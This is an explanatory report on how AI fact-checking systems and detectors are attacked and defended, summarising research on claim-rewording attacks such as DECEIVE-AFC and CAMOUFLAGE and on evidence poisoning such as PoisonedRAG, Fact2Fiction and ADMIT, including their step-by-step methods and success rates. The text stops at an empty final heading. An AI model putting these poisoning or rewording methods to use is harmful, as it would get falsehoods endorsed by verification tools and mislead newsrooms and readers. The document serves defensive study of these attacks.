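# Security risks of AI fact-checking tools: how verification systems are attacked and how newsrooms can protect them

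## How AI fact-checking tools work and where they can be attacked

An automated fact-checking system takes a claim, searches for evidence about it and returns a verdict, usually with a written justification. The verdict is a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Fact-checkers often use these systems alongside detectors, classifiers that estimate whether AI made or altered an image, recording, video or text. Both kinds of tool work on material from strangers, such as social media posts, web pages and files that readers send in. Most of their security problems arise because someone who wants a falsehood to pass can shape what the tools receive.

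The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a body at the Poynter Institute in the United States, surveyed 141 fact-checking organisations in February 2026. According to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their workflows and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%. These figures include translation tools and general chatbots, so they overstate how many organisations run a system that issues verdicts.

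### One claim, four stages

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides automated fact-checking into four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict and justification. One of its examples is the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France. The Millau Viaduct, a road bridge in the south, is taller, at 343 metres compared with the tower's 330.

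Suppose a guest makes the claim on television. Claim detection starts with a transcript, which the software splits into sentences to find the ones worth checking. The choice depends on whether evidence could settle the sentence and whether it would do harm if false. Evidence could settle the Eiffel Tower claim, but the claim would probably do no harm. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs a large system of this kind. Its classifier builds on BERT, an early language model from Google. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how words follow and relate to one another, and the newer generative ones write answers to questions. The classifier labels each sentence by the type of claim it makes and discards predictions, since nobody can verify them yet. Full Fact says the system takes in about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, which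 the labelling reduces to tens of thousands. Human fact-checkers may never see the sentences removed at this stage.

The next step is retrieval, the search for relevant passages on the web or in a document collection. Older methods count the words a passage shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Newer ones use a language model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The system then ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the claim's. Full Fact uses this technique to spot repeats of claims it has already checked. According to its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), comparing vectors alone often mixed up different people or places, so its engineers added a component that compares the names.

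Both methods rank pages by similarity to the claim, not by accuracy. A web page that wrongly calls the Eiffel Tower the tallest structure in France may well rank above an accurate page about a viaduct, because it resembles the claim more closely. Evidence poisoning, which means planting or altering documents so that a system retrieves them, depends on this weakness.

In the third stage, the system compares the claim with the retrieved passages and picks a label. In an example, Liu and colleagues wrongly write that buildings such as Tour First, an office tower near Paris, are now taller than the Eiffel Tower. Tour First is only 231 metres high. A system that retrieved their sentence would return the correct verdict, refuted, for a wrong reason. FEVER, the benchmark researchers have used most, has a score designed to catch this. It counts a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also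 found a complete set of the right evidence.

The justification comes last. It lets readers see why the system chose its label, but it also makes the verdict more persuasive, even when it is wrong. Attackers can also learn from a detailed justification which pieces of evidence mattered.

### Agents and detectors

Early systems ran these stages once, in a fixed order. Many newer ones use an agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. Given the Eiffel Tower claim, an agent might search separately for the tower's height, the tallest structure in France, and whether a bridge counts as a structure, then combine the answers. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider change as a move from narrow classification to flexible reasoning, which makes systems newly dependent on prompt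 wording and retrieval quality. Each extra search also brings in more pages that an outsider may have written. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can carry an error from one step into the next.

AI agents can already do impressive fact-checking work. Mike Caulfield, who has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years, left an agent running overnight in November 2026 to check 82 photographs from X. One purported to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that dated their first meeting to around 2009, and it noticed that the shelf held Xbox copies of the game, which weren't released until June 2005. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) calls many of the results brilliant but says they need human validation. He is describing his own tool,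 and he gives no error rate and doesn't mention any attacks on it.

A detector examines the file itself, rather than looking for evidence about the picture as Caulfield's agent did. Developers train it on genuine and AI-made examples, and it returns the probability that a new file is AI-made. Newsrooms can get several detectors from vera.ai, a European research project that ended in 2025. *And that's a wrap!* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), lists detectors for images, synthetic speech and machine-written text, plus one for videos with swapped or re-enacted faces. Journalists reach them through Truly Media, a shared workspace for verification, or the Verification Plugin, a free browser extension. Deutsche Welle (DW), a German broadcaster and project partner, reports in *Completing vera.ai* that more than 160,000 people a week used the plugin in early 2026. Bellingcat, an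 investigative journalism group, notes in its guide that only registered users can open the plugin's synthetic-image and deepfake detectors. This probably helps security a little, since a forger without an account cannot keep testing and adjusting a picture until it passes.

A detector's score does not measure whether the caption is accurate. A genuine photograph of a flood in one country can illustrate a false story about another country, and the detector will correctly rate it as genuine.

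### What people still decide

Full Fact's staff ask AI models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text itself contains the answer. They never ask a model whether a claim is true. People choose what to check, do the research, contact whoever made the claim and write the article, and colleagues then review it. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools, and IFCN reported that Full Fact was offering them to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes the same division of labour among its Arab partners, whose fact-checkers remain responsible for reviewing the output.

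Most of the profession seems to want AI in a supporting role. In the IFCN survey, 73% expected it to play one over the next three years, and the share expecting it to lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, who saw AI systems that write context notes for social media posts as a complement to professional work, not a replacement. Caulfield, however, thinks that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that runs in batches.

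Full Fact's reason for the rule, given in February 2025, was that no model could reliably determine whether a claim was true. Models have improved a great deal since then, and results like Caulfield's weaken that reason. The rule still makes sense for security, because an attacker cannot trick a tool into endorsing a falsehood if nobody asks it for a verdict. The attacker can still try to keep a claim off the list or fill the list with junk.

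### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker's obvious aims are to make a fact-checking tool endorse a false claim or reject a true one. Preventing a verdict can work nearly as well, because a rumour marked "not enough evidence" can keep circulating. Some attackers want to waste staff time, which doesn't require fooling anyone. In the IFCN survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, so a modest influx of plausible claims could occupy a whole team. Others want to steal material, such as unpublished drafts or the names of confidential sources.

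What the attacker can achieve depends on what the attacker controls.

| The attacker controls | Way in | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Wording of a post, speech or reader's tip | A wrong verdict, a claim that escapes detection, or wasted staff time |
| The evidence | Web pages and documents that the system retrieves | A false claim endorsed, a true one rejected, or an agent that follows hidden instructions |
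| The media file | An image, recording or video | A misleading detector score |
| The supplier | The company behind a model, search service or software component | Altered results, an outage or stolen data for many newsrooms at once |
| The newsroom's accounts | Passwords and access keys | Stolen drafts and sources, or changed settings and results |

Anyone with a social media account can do the first. Controlling a supplier or a newsroom's accounts usually takes a break-in or help from an insider, but it gives the attacker far more power.

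Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer of an online service does. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate which changes will move its output. Liu and colleagues record access separately for the retrieval model and the verdict model, since an attacker may know one but not the other. All 38 claim attacks in their survey work as black-box attacks, and only one also drew on a verdict model's internal predictions. They think white-box attacks on the verdict stage are underexplored and deserve more work now that powerful open-source models are common. A newsroom that runs a model with downloadable weights should assume that an attacker can download it too and test attacks on it in private.

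### Errors that someone causes on purpose

The mistake about Tour First is an ordinary error, in which somebody got a fact wrong and a system that found the sentence would repeat it. If somebody instead published a dozen pages asserting that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France, so that a system would retrieve them, the result would be an induced error. The two kinds of error look the same to the user. But ordinary errors occur more or less at random, while an attacker chooses which claim to target and when. Running the check again offers little protection against an attack, because the second search is likely to find the same planted pages.

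Accuracy on a clean test, one that nobody has tampered with, does not measure security. A newsroom might accept a system that misjudges 5% of ordinary claims. But an attacker can try 20 rewordings of one false claim and publish whichever gets past the system. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so this figure only illustrates how repeated attempts can turn a small error rate into a large chance of success.

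An older experiment shows that accuracy on unaltered data can even rank systems in the wrong order. Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024), whose results Liu and colleagues reproduce, took Chinese claims with their evidence and had GPT-4 write new pairs. These reversed the stated facts, but the evidence still supported or refuted the claim as before. The change should mislead a system that relies on patterns in the dataset, such as treating certain phrases as a sign of falsehood, instead of comparing the claim with the evidence. Chinese DeBERTa, a specialised model, narrowly beat GPT-4-Turbo on the original pairs (86.69% to 85.60%) but did worse on the new ones (57.84% to 65.20%). Those models are out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The pairs were also not designed to fool any particular system, so a determined attacker might have lowered the scores further.

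Security studies report an attack success rate, broadly the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong result, but definitions vary. According to Liu and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) count the share of targeted claims whose verdict flips in the intended direction. They separately report a system fail rate, the share for which the attack produces any incorrect verdict. Suppose an attacker wants 100 true claims to be refuted, and 40 come back as refuted and 15 as not enough evidence. The attack success rate is 40% and the system fail rate is 55%. The system fail rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who only wants to keep claims from being confirmed. Other studies give only the fall in accuracy, which fits neither definition, so percentages from different papers often cannot be compared.

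### The state of the research

Liu and colleagues count 53 published attacks: 38 on claims, 13 on evidence and 2 that use newly written pairs of claim and evidence. Only 13 of the 53 had a matching defence, 10 of them in the first group, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. (Their detailed list of evidence attacks has 14 entries, so the total may be one too low.)

The total of 53 attacks overstates the number of separate dangers, because 17 of the 38 claim attacks come from a single 2025 benchmark and are small edits such as typos, contractions and swapped letters. "Matching defence" is also a generous term, since it means only that researchers tested a countermeasure against the attack and saw some improvement. Liu and colleagues list a defence for claims that require reasoning about dates across several pages, but elsewhere they name the same attack among those that remain unsolved. The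 defences are also oddly distributed. Seven address one hand-written set of test pairs from 2019, while 11 of the 13 evidence attacks have none. For tools that search the open web, the missing evidence defences are the more serious gap.

The survey's datasets are also all text, many of them built from Wikipedia, and it includes just one attack designed for agents, so it barely covers forged images and recordings or the kind of agent Caulfield left running overnight. Wei and colleagues, who cover work up to June 2026, find that research on language models as the vulnerable part of a verification system is still comparatively limited, though clearly growing. They want evaluations to measure how much harm an attacker could do with a given budget, as well as accuracy on a fixed test.

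## Rewording a claim so that the system misjudges it

A claim attack rewords a claim without changing its meaning so that the system reaches a wrong verdict. Whoever writes a post chooses its wording, which affects the system's search queries, the evidence it finds and its final comparison of the claim with that evidence.

Suppose someone falsely posts that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France. A system would probably search for "tallest structure in France" and find lists with the Millau Viaduct at the top. If the post instead says that nothing in France stands taller than the iron tower that served as the gateway to the 1889 World's Fair, most readers will still recognise the tower. But a system that takes its keywords from the sentence may search for "iron tower gateway 1889 World's Fair" and find histories of the fair. Many of these include the true statement that the tower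 was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, which appears to support the claim. The viaduct doesn't come up because it only opened in 2004. A good current agent would probably identify the tower in this invented example and search again.

Retrieval is a weak point even without an attack. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave systems evidence chosen by human annotators instead of the passages the systems had retrieved, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On social media posts about climate, retrieved passages made language models less accurate than having no evidence. An attacker who can disrupt the search therefore has a lot to gain.

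### Early attacks

In 2019 the FEVER 2.0 contest invited teams to break each other's fact-checking systems. One team used GPT-2, an early language model, to blend facts from several sources into a single claim. According to Liu and colleagues, these claims disrupted evidence retrieval so badly that systems got a FEVER score of zero even where they chose the right label. Misjudging a garbled or mislabelled claim isn't evidence of a weakness in the system, so *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) introduced scores that account for the correctness of the attacking claims. By that measure, the paper's hand-written rules were more effective than a state-of-the-art automatic method.

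Atanasova and colleagues (2020) then found trigger words that flip a verdict when an attacker adds them to a claim. They worked best at turning "supported" into "refuted". Other attacks replace letters with look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. The word looks the same to a reader, but the software receives an unfamiliar word. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FactEval*, tested 17 kinds of small edit and found that these edits could still mislead verifiers built on language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral.

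Ordinary informal language can also make a system miss evidence. When Kim and colleagues (2021) had a language model rewrite FEVER claims as casual conversation, one retriever's recall (the share of relevant documents it found) fell from 90% to 72.2%.

### How DECEIVE-AFC works

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for rewordings that make a system misjudge a claim. It targets systems that combine a language model with live web search. The attack changes only the claim, whereas Fact2Fiction plants false documents.

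The program uses three kinds of strategy. The first is meant to disrupt the search with rare synonyms, indirect references to people and places, irrelevant background, or keywords scattered across several clauses. The second makes the claim harder to reason about, for example by adding double negatives or a true but unrelated statement. The third turns a simple fact into a chain of facts. A system given the World's Fair version of the Eiffel Tower claim must work out which tower it refers to, find its height, and then look for anything taller. A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

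The attack runs in a loop of up to ten rounds:

1. A generator, for which Ou and colleagues used GPT-4o, rewords the claim.
2. A surrogate victim, which stands in for the real target, checks the new version. This was a GPT-4o model with web search.
3. An evaluator compares the surrogate's verdict and justification with those it gave for the original claim, while a separate module checks that the meaning hasn't drifted.
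4. A planner uses both results to decide whether to stop, refine the wording, or switch to another strategy.

In a transfer attack, the attacker rewords a claim until it fools a system they can query freely, then uses it on the real target. A newsroom can't stop this by limiting how many checks each user may run, because all the trial and error happens on the first system.

During the search, the program accepts a rewording only if it passes two tests of meaning. One language model must rate its similarity to the original claim at 0.85 or higher out of 1, and a second model must find that each version implies the other. For the final count, Ou and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that neither version contradict the other. People reviewed the cases that met only this looser standard.

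### The results and their limits

The test used 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true and half false. The three targets were DEFAME, HiSS and LEMMA, all research systems from 2023 or 2024. For comparison, Ou and colleagues tried four character-level attacks from FactEval: look-alike characters, swapped letters, phonetic misspellings and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits.

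| | DEFAME | HiSS | LEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original claims | 78.7% | 77.5% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy under character-level attacks | 70.6–73.1% | 69.1–73.4% | 55.2–59.7% |
| Accuracy under DECEIVE-AFC | 53.7% | 61.9% | 51.1% |
| Attack success, character-level | 5.8–8.9% | 4.3–8.5% | 6.7–12.1% |
| Attack success, DECEIVE-AFC | 31.4% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

(The HiSS ranges leave out leetspeak, because HiSS mostly refused to judge those claims.)

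A system that gave the same answer every time would score about 50% on this set, so DEFAME ended up barely better than guessing. LEMMA did too, but it started from a lower score.

Ou and colleagues define attack success as the share of reworded claims that pass the meaning checks and get a wrong verdict, but their success rates don't all seem to use the same base. For the character-level attacks, the success rate is almost equal to the fall in accuracy, which suggests that it is a share of all claims. For DECEIVE-AFC on DEFAME, the success rate is 31.4%, while accuracy fell by 25 points, or about 32% of the verdicts that had been correct. This suggests that the base is only the claims the system had judged correctly. The accuracy figures are safer to compare, and DECEIVE-AFC is still the strongest attack in every case, though on LEMMA it beats leetspeak by only four points.

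The surrogate scored 90.5% on the original claims and 57.4% on the reworded ones. Ou and colleagues say the first score was high because the model could often find a published fact-check containing the claim and its verdict. Some of the drop may therefore have come from hiding that fact-check rather than from confusing the system's reasoning. A new rumour has no published fact-check to hide, so the attack might do less damage there, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

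The models are the biggest limitation. GPT-4o is old by now, and other recent studies of claim attacks also used older or smaller models. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a commercial product. Its attack also rewrites a claim repeatedly, but it queries the real target, up to ten times per claim. On 500 political claims, the attack made 19.95% of initially correct verdicts wrong for Sonar, a search-based model from Perplexity, and 97.02% for ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automated fact-checking systems. The ClaimBuster figure should be heavily discounted, because the study counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer and ClaimBuster often gave that answer.

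An agent built on a late-2026 model would probably resist these particular rewordings better than DEFAME did. But attackers can use better models too, so it's hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### Has the meaning really stayed the same?

Bethany and colleagues found that successful rewordings were longer and harder to read than the originals, and more often contained words like "might" and "reportedly". It's easier to defend a claim that something reportedly happened than a claim that it happened, so a system that changes its verdict may simply be judging a different claim.

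*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack's measured success rate can be greatly inflated by rewordings that change the claim's meaning. In one example, the false claim was that the film *Reign Over Me*, released in 2007, was made in 2010. Mistral-7B, a small language model, reworded it to give the correct year, along with a rumour about 2005. The verifier changed its verdict, which a conventional count would record as a successful attack. *AtomEval* instead splits each claim into small facts and counts a success only if the new version still implies all of them. In the most extreme case, where Mistral-7B weakened or removed details, the success rate fell from 78.40% to 0.27%.

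Similarity scores do little to catch rewordings that change a claim's meaning. When GPT-4.1 did the same kind of rewording, 41.07% of attempts changed the verdict and 40.27% also passed a similarity threshold of 0.65, but only 2.13% kept the false claim intact. DECEIVE-AFC's final threshold of 0.7 is not much stricter. Its contradiction check and human review should remove many bad cases, and Ou and colleagues show that checking during the search matters. Without that check, the verdict flipped for 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% counted as valid successes.

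Some attacks still succeed under the stricter count. GPT-4.1's more complex rewordings had a valid success rate of 51.66% against a verifier based on BERT, compared with 15.11% for Mistral-7B's, which suggests that more capable models write more effective attacks. Against a newer verifier based on Gemma-7B, however, no method exceeded 9%. Each attack was limited to one attempt without feedback, so a persistent attacker might do better.

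An attacker may not need to preserve a claim's exact meaning, because a vague post succeeds if readers come away believing the falsehood. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims using 15 propaganda techniques, such as slogans and appeals to popularity. They let the meaning shift as long as false claims stayed false and true ones stayed true. Vagueness did the most damage. Changing "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months", for instance, removes a detail that the search could match and the evidence could contradict. On average, vague wording cut the recall of a word-matching retriever by 54 percentage points and that of a vector-based one by 44. Even when the verifier received the right evidence, it accepted 27% of the vague false claims that it had previously rejected.

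On FEVER claims, again with the right evidence supplied, a technique chosen at random got a false claim accepted 7% of the time. An attacker who could test every version and keep the most damaging one succeeded 75.9% of the time. I don't expect the second figure in practice, for two reasons related to the experiment's design.

The verifiers could only answer true or false, so they could not call a vague claim unverifiable. Leite and colleagues also kept any technique that preserved the label in more than 80% of the cases they checked, so some reworded claims may no longer have matched their labels. An attacker who always picks the most damaging version will tend to pick those.

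### Hiding a rumour from existing fact-checks

Claim matching links a new post to an existing fact-check, as Full Fact's system does when it looks for repeated claims. An attacker can defeat it without causing a wrong verdict, by rewording a debunked rumour so that the system misses the match. The rumour then circulates without the correction, or staff waste time checking it again.

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models match a claim to an existing fact-check after the kinds of edits that ordinary users make: capitals, typos, negation, replaced names, changes of dialect and rewrites by a language model. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right fact-check appears nearer the top of the first 20 results. One small model lost 35 points when the claim was in capitals, because it treats "apple" and "Apple" as different words. NV-Embed-v2,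 a much larger model, lost at most 2.4 points when matching posts to short summaries of fact-checks. But replacing every name lowered its score by 13 points when it had to match posts to full articles. A second model that re-sorted the top 50 results recovered very little of that loss.

Rewording a claim with a language model sometimes improved the match, probably because the model added useful search terms, so rewording doesn't always hide a rumour. But nobody had tuned these edits to defeat the matcher, and an attacker who did could probably reduce its accuracy further.

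### Defences

The most developed defence is claim normalisation, in which a language model rewrites each incoming claim in plain, standard wording before the search. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, normalisation with GPT-4o raised a small matching model's score from 68 to 78 on claims with typos and from 66 to 75 on claims with replaced names. Adding two kinds of extra training brought the scores to 88 and 89. On claims from a different source, the best combination gained about 10 points. NV-Embed-v2, a strong matching model, gained less than one point from normalisation on those claims, so a newsroom that already uses such a model may not need normalisation.

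Bethany and colleagues tested a similar defence against deliberate attacks by having GPT-4o simplify the reworded claims. This cut the attack success rate from 19.95% to 10.43% on Sonar and from 97.02% to 58.28% on ClaimBuster. These reductions are useful, but the attacks were not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about it could add the same simplification step to the attack loop and keep only the rewordings that still work. Normalisation can also make the system check the wrong claim if the model drops an important qualifier or guesses the wrong name. Searching with both the original and the normalised wording would reduce that risk.

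Ou and colleagues propose two other defences but don't test them. One is to train the verifier on pairs of original and reworded claims. The other is to check the system's interpretation of the claim, its queries and its evidence before it reaches a verdict. In the Eiffel Tower example, this check should flag a query about the World's Fair, because it doesn't address which structure is tallest.

Written guidance for agents could help with this. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives them instructions based on how human experts work, including how to split a claim into questions, refine a query and decide when to stop searching. It also requires them to search for counter-evidence. An agent that followed that rule would look for structures in France taller than the Eiffel Tower and quickly find the viaduct. The guidance still needs a separate test with reworded claims, because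 better results on ordinary claims wouldn't prove that it withstands an attacker. Meanwhile, a tool that displays its queries gives the fact-checker a chance to spot a misdirected search.

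## Planting false documents for the system to retrieve

Evidence poisoning changes what the search finds without changing the claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted page must meet to work. The system has to retrieve the page (the retrieval condition), and the page then has to lead the language model to the answer the attacker wants, which in fact-checking is a verdict (the generation condition).

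In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that a search has found. Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states a false answer. They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2.68 million passages. A system running on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the 100 target questions.

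Texts that met only one of the conditions succeeded much less often. When the planted texts just repeated the question, the system retrieved all of them but gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Plausible false passages without the question-like part succeeded 69% of the time, because the system retrieved only about half of them.

However, the test that produced the 97% figure was easy for the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker had written 96% of them, so the model had almost no true evidence to use.

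### Earlier attacks on fact-checking systems

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested planted documents against fact-checking systems in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. They used Grover, a model that writes realistic fake news, to produce ten articles for each claim in the FEVER fact-checking dataset. Adding these articles to the Wikipedia passages that the systems search cut one system's accuracy from 73% to 29%. Accuracy still fell to 35% when the system could retrieve only one planted sentence. In a second experiment, they added a paraphrase of the claim to existing articles, and accuracy fell to 33%.

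The planted text reduced accuracy most on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, where there was little or no true evidence to counter it. Accuracy on these claims fell from 72% to 18%, compared with 74% to 40% on claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Grover copied the claim outright in about 20% of cases, which probably exaggerated the drop somewhat.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes planting false evidence from camouflaging true evidence. An attacker can camouflage evidence by rewriting a sentence to omit the relevant fact, or by swapping letters for look-alikes, as some attacks on claims do. The most effective camouflage attack cut accuracy on true claims from 89% to 26%, mostly by changing verdicts to "not enough information".

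Camouflage worked only when the attacker could replace the original sentence, which is difficult on a government or newspaper website. Planting doesn't require editing an existing page, and anyone can add a new one to the web. Adding one planted sentence alongside the true evidence cut accuracy on false claims from 71% to 44%, and adding two cut it to 38%. The systems tested used BERT-era models, so these percentages don't describe current systems, but attackers still need less access to plant text than to camouflage it.

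### How Fact2Fiction works

PoisonedRAG targets systems that search once, using the question itself. Agents that split a claim into smaller questions are harder to fool this way. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG would plant statements from supposed friends confirming the letter. But an agent that also looks for the origin of the story can find Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple, and reject the claim.

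Fact2Fiction therefore tries to predict the smaller questions and plant an answer to each. The paper illustrates this with another example, the false claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening.

The attacker first submits the claim to the target system and reads its answer. The system refutes the claim and explains that the bill slightly limits community gardening but still lets people grow and trade their own food. A language model, the Planner, then splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions, which might include whether the bill explicitly bans gardening and how the public reacted to it.

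Next, the Planner uses the system's own justification to draft a false answer to every sub-question, keeping the answers consistent with one another. For example, it writes that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit personal gardening. This directly contradicts the reason the system gave for its verdict, whereas a generic false answer would claim only that the bill restricts gardening.

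The attacker can plant only so many documents, so the Planner also decides how to divide them. It gives each sub-question a weight between 0 and 10, based on how much the justification depended on it. With *m* documents to plant and *l* sub-questions, sub-question *k* receives

*m<sub>k</sub>* = *m* × *w<sub>k</sub>* / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>l</sub>*)

documents, rounded to a whole number. Suppose the attacker has 8 documents and four sub-questions with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The weights add up to 8, so the first sub-question gets 8 × 4/8 = 4 documents, the second gets 2, and the others get 1 each. An even split would give every sub-question 2, which wastes documents on the public's reaction while the question that decides the verdict gets half as many.

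Finally, the Planner predicts up to five search queries for each sub-question. A second model, the Executor, writes documents of about 30 words that reflect the planned answers, to satisfy the generation condition. For the retrieval condition, it combines each document with one of the predicted queries so that the document will rank highly if the system searches for something similar.

### What the attack achieved

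He and colleagues tested the attack on DEFAME, which plans its searches as it goes, and InFact, which works through a list of sub-questions and won a 2024 fact-checking contest. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has its own fixed collection of documents, gathered through Google Search. They used only claims that each system had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

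The collections averaged about 823 clean items per claim, so planting 1% meant adding about eight documents. Both the attack and the target systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rates in the table count only exact reversals.

| Verdicts reversed | DEFAME, 1% planted | DEFAME, 8% planted | InFact, 1% planted | InFact, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare repetition or denial of the claim | 17.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
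| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Fact2Fiction without answers aimed at the justification | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Fact2Fiction without weights | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
| Fact2Fiction without predicted queries | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |

If any wrong verdict counts, Fact2Fiction's figures for 1% rise to 55.8% on DEFAME and 65.3% on InFact.

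The model reads only the documents the system retrieves, so planted documents that make up 1% of the collection can be a much larger share of what it reads. On DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's eight or so planted documents made up 64.8% of the retrieved evidence. PoisonedRAG's share was slightly higher, at 65.6%, but it reversed fewer verdicts, so Fact2Fiction's advantage on DEFAME came from what its documents said. On InFact, planted documents made up only about a quarter of the retrieved evidence and still reversed 46% of verdicts.

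The last three rows of the table show what each part of the method adds. Weighting matters most when documents are scarce. Without it, Fact2Fiction did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG on InFact with a 1% budget, but at 8% there were enough documents to cover every sub-question without weighting. Predicted queries matter most with a large budget, where they added 14 points on DEFAME and 12 on InFact.

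Simply repeating or denying the claim reversed 15% to 18% of verdicts. Part of that may be noise, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run. The size of the lead over PoisonedRAG is also uncertain, because an appendix lists 25.2% for PoisonedRAG on DEFAME, while the main results list 33.5% for what appears to be the same test.

The choice of model also makes a big difference. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, planting 1% reversed only 24.4% or 25.5% of verdicts, and the attack's lead over PoisonedRAG shrank to three or four points. Planting 8% still reversed about 46%. Attackers also benefit from better models. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the documents, success at 1% against the original DEFAME rose from 42.4% to 50.9%. All of these models are old by now, so the percentages are not estimates for a late-2026 system.

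### Do published justifications help attackers?

He et al. conclude that justifications force a choice between transparency and security, since using them raised attack success by up to 12.4 points. That increase, from 33.6% to 46.0% on InFact, comes entirely from the weights. At the same budget, aiming the false answers at the justification added only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact. At a budget of 8%, the weights added only three or four points, so the justification seems most useful to an attacker who has few documents and must decide where to put them.

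An attack can also work without access to the target's justifications. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that never queries the target. It searches the web for real evidence against a false claim, then revises a passage until a stand-in fact-checker accepts the claim despite that evidence. For example, flat denials failed to support the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The passage that worked acknowledged Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but presented The Hague as the capital in practice.

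The attack planted five passages per claim and the system retrieved ten, so at least half of the retrieved passages were genuine. The attack still produced the intended verdict for 75% of claims, averaged over 11 language models. This rate can't be compared directly with Fact2Fiction's 42.4%, because the claims and collections were different and most of the tests used a single search instead of an agent. But the result shows that hiding justifications wouldn't remove the danger. Hiding them would also make it harder for an editor to notice that a verdict rests on a strange source, so it seems not worth doing for most newsrooms.

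### Three defences against Fact2Fiction

He and colleagues first tried paraphrasing, in which the system checks a reworded version of the claim that the attacker hasn't seen. With 1% planted, this cut Fact2Fiction's success from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. The effect is small because Fact2Fiction's documents match the likely sub-questions, which change little when the claim is reworded.

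The second defence removes documents that are suspiciously alike. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity and discards the more uniform group. PoisonedRAG's texts all address the same claim in similar words, so its success rate on DEFAME fell from 33.5% to 10.0%. Fact2Fiction's texts are more varied and still reversed 26.0% of verdicts on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact.

That is a useful reduction, but on DEFAME the share of other wrong verdicts, such as "not enough evidence", rose from about 13% to 21%. The filter may have removed good evidence along with the bad, or the remaining planted documents may have left the system undecided. Either way, the filter gives less protection than the headline figure suggests against an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct verdict.

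The third defence measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Garbled text and hidden instructions tend to score high. But Fact2Fiction's documents are fluent prose, and their scores overlapped too much with those of genuine documents for any cut-off to separate the two well.

Wu and colleagues tested an intuitive defence against their attack, judging each retrieved passage separately and taking a majority vote, and found that it raised the attack's success by 21 points on average. Genuine passages often don't settle a claim on their own, so many of them probably produced votes of "not enough information", while the planted passages gave a definite answer.

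### Getting a page in front of the system

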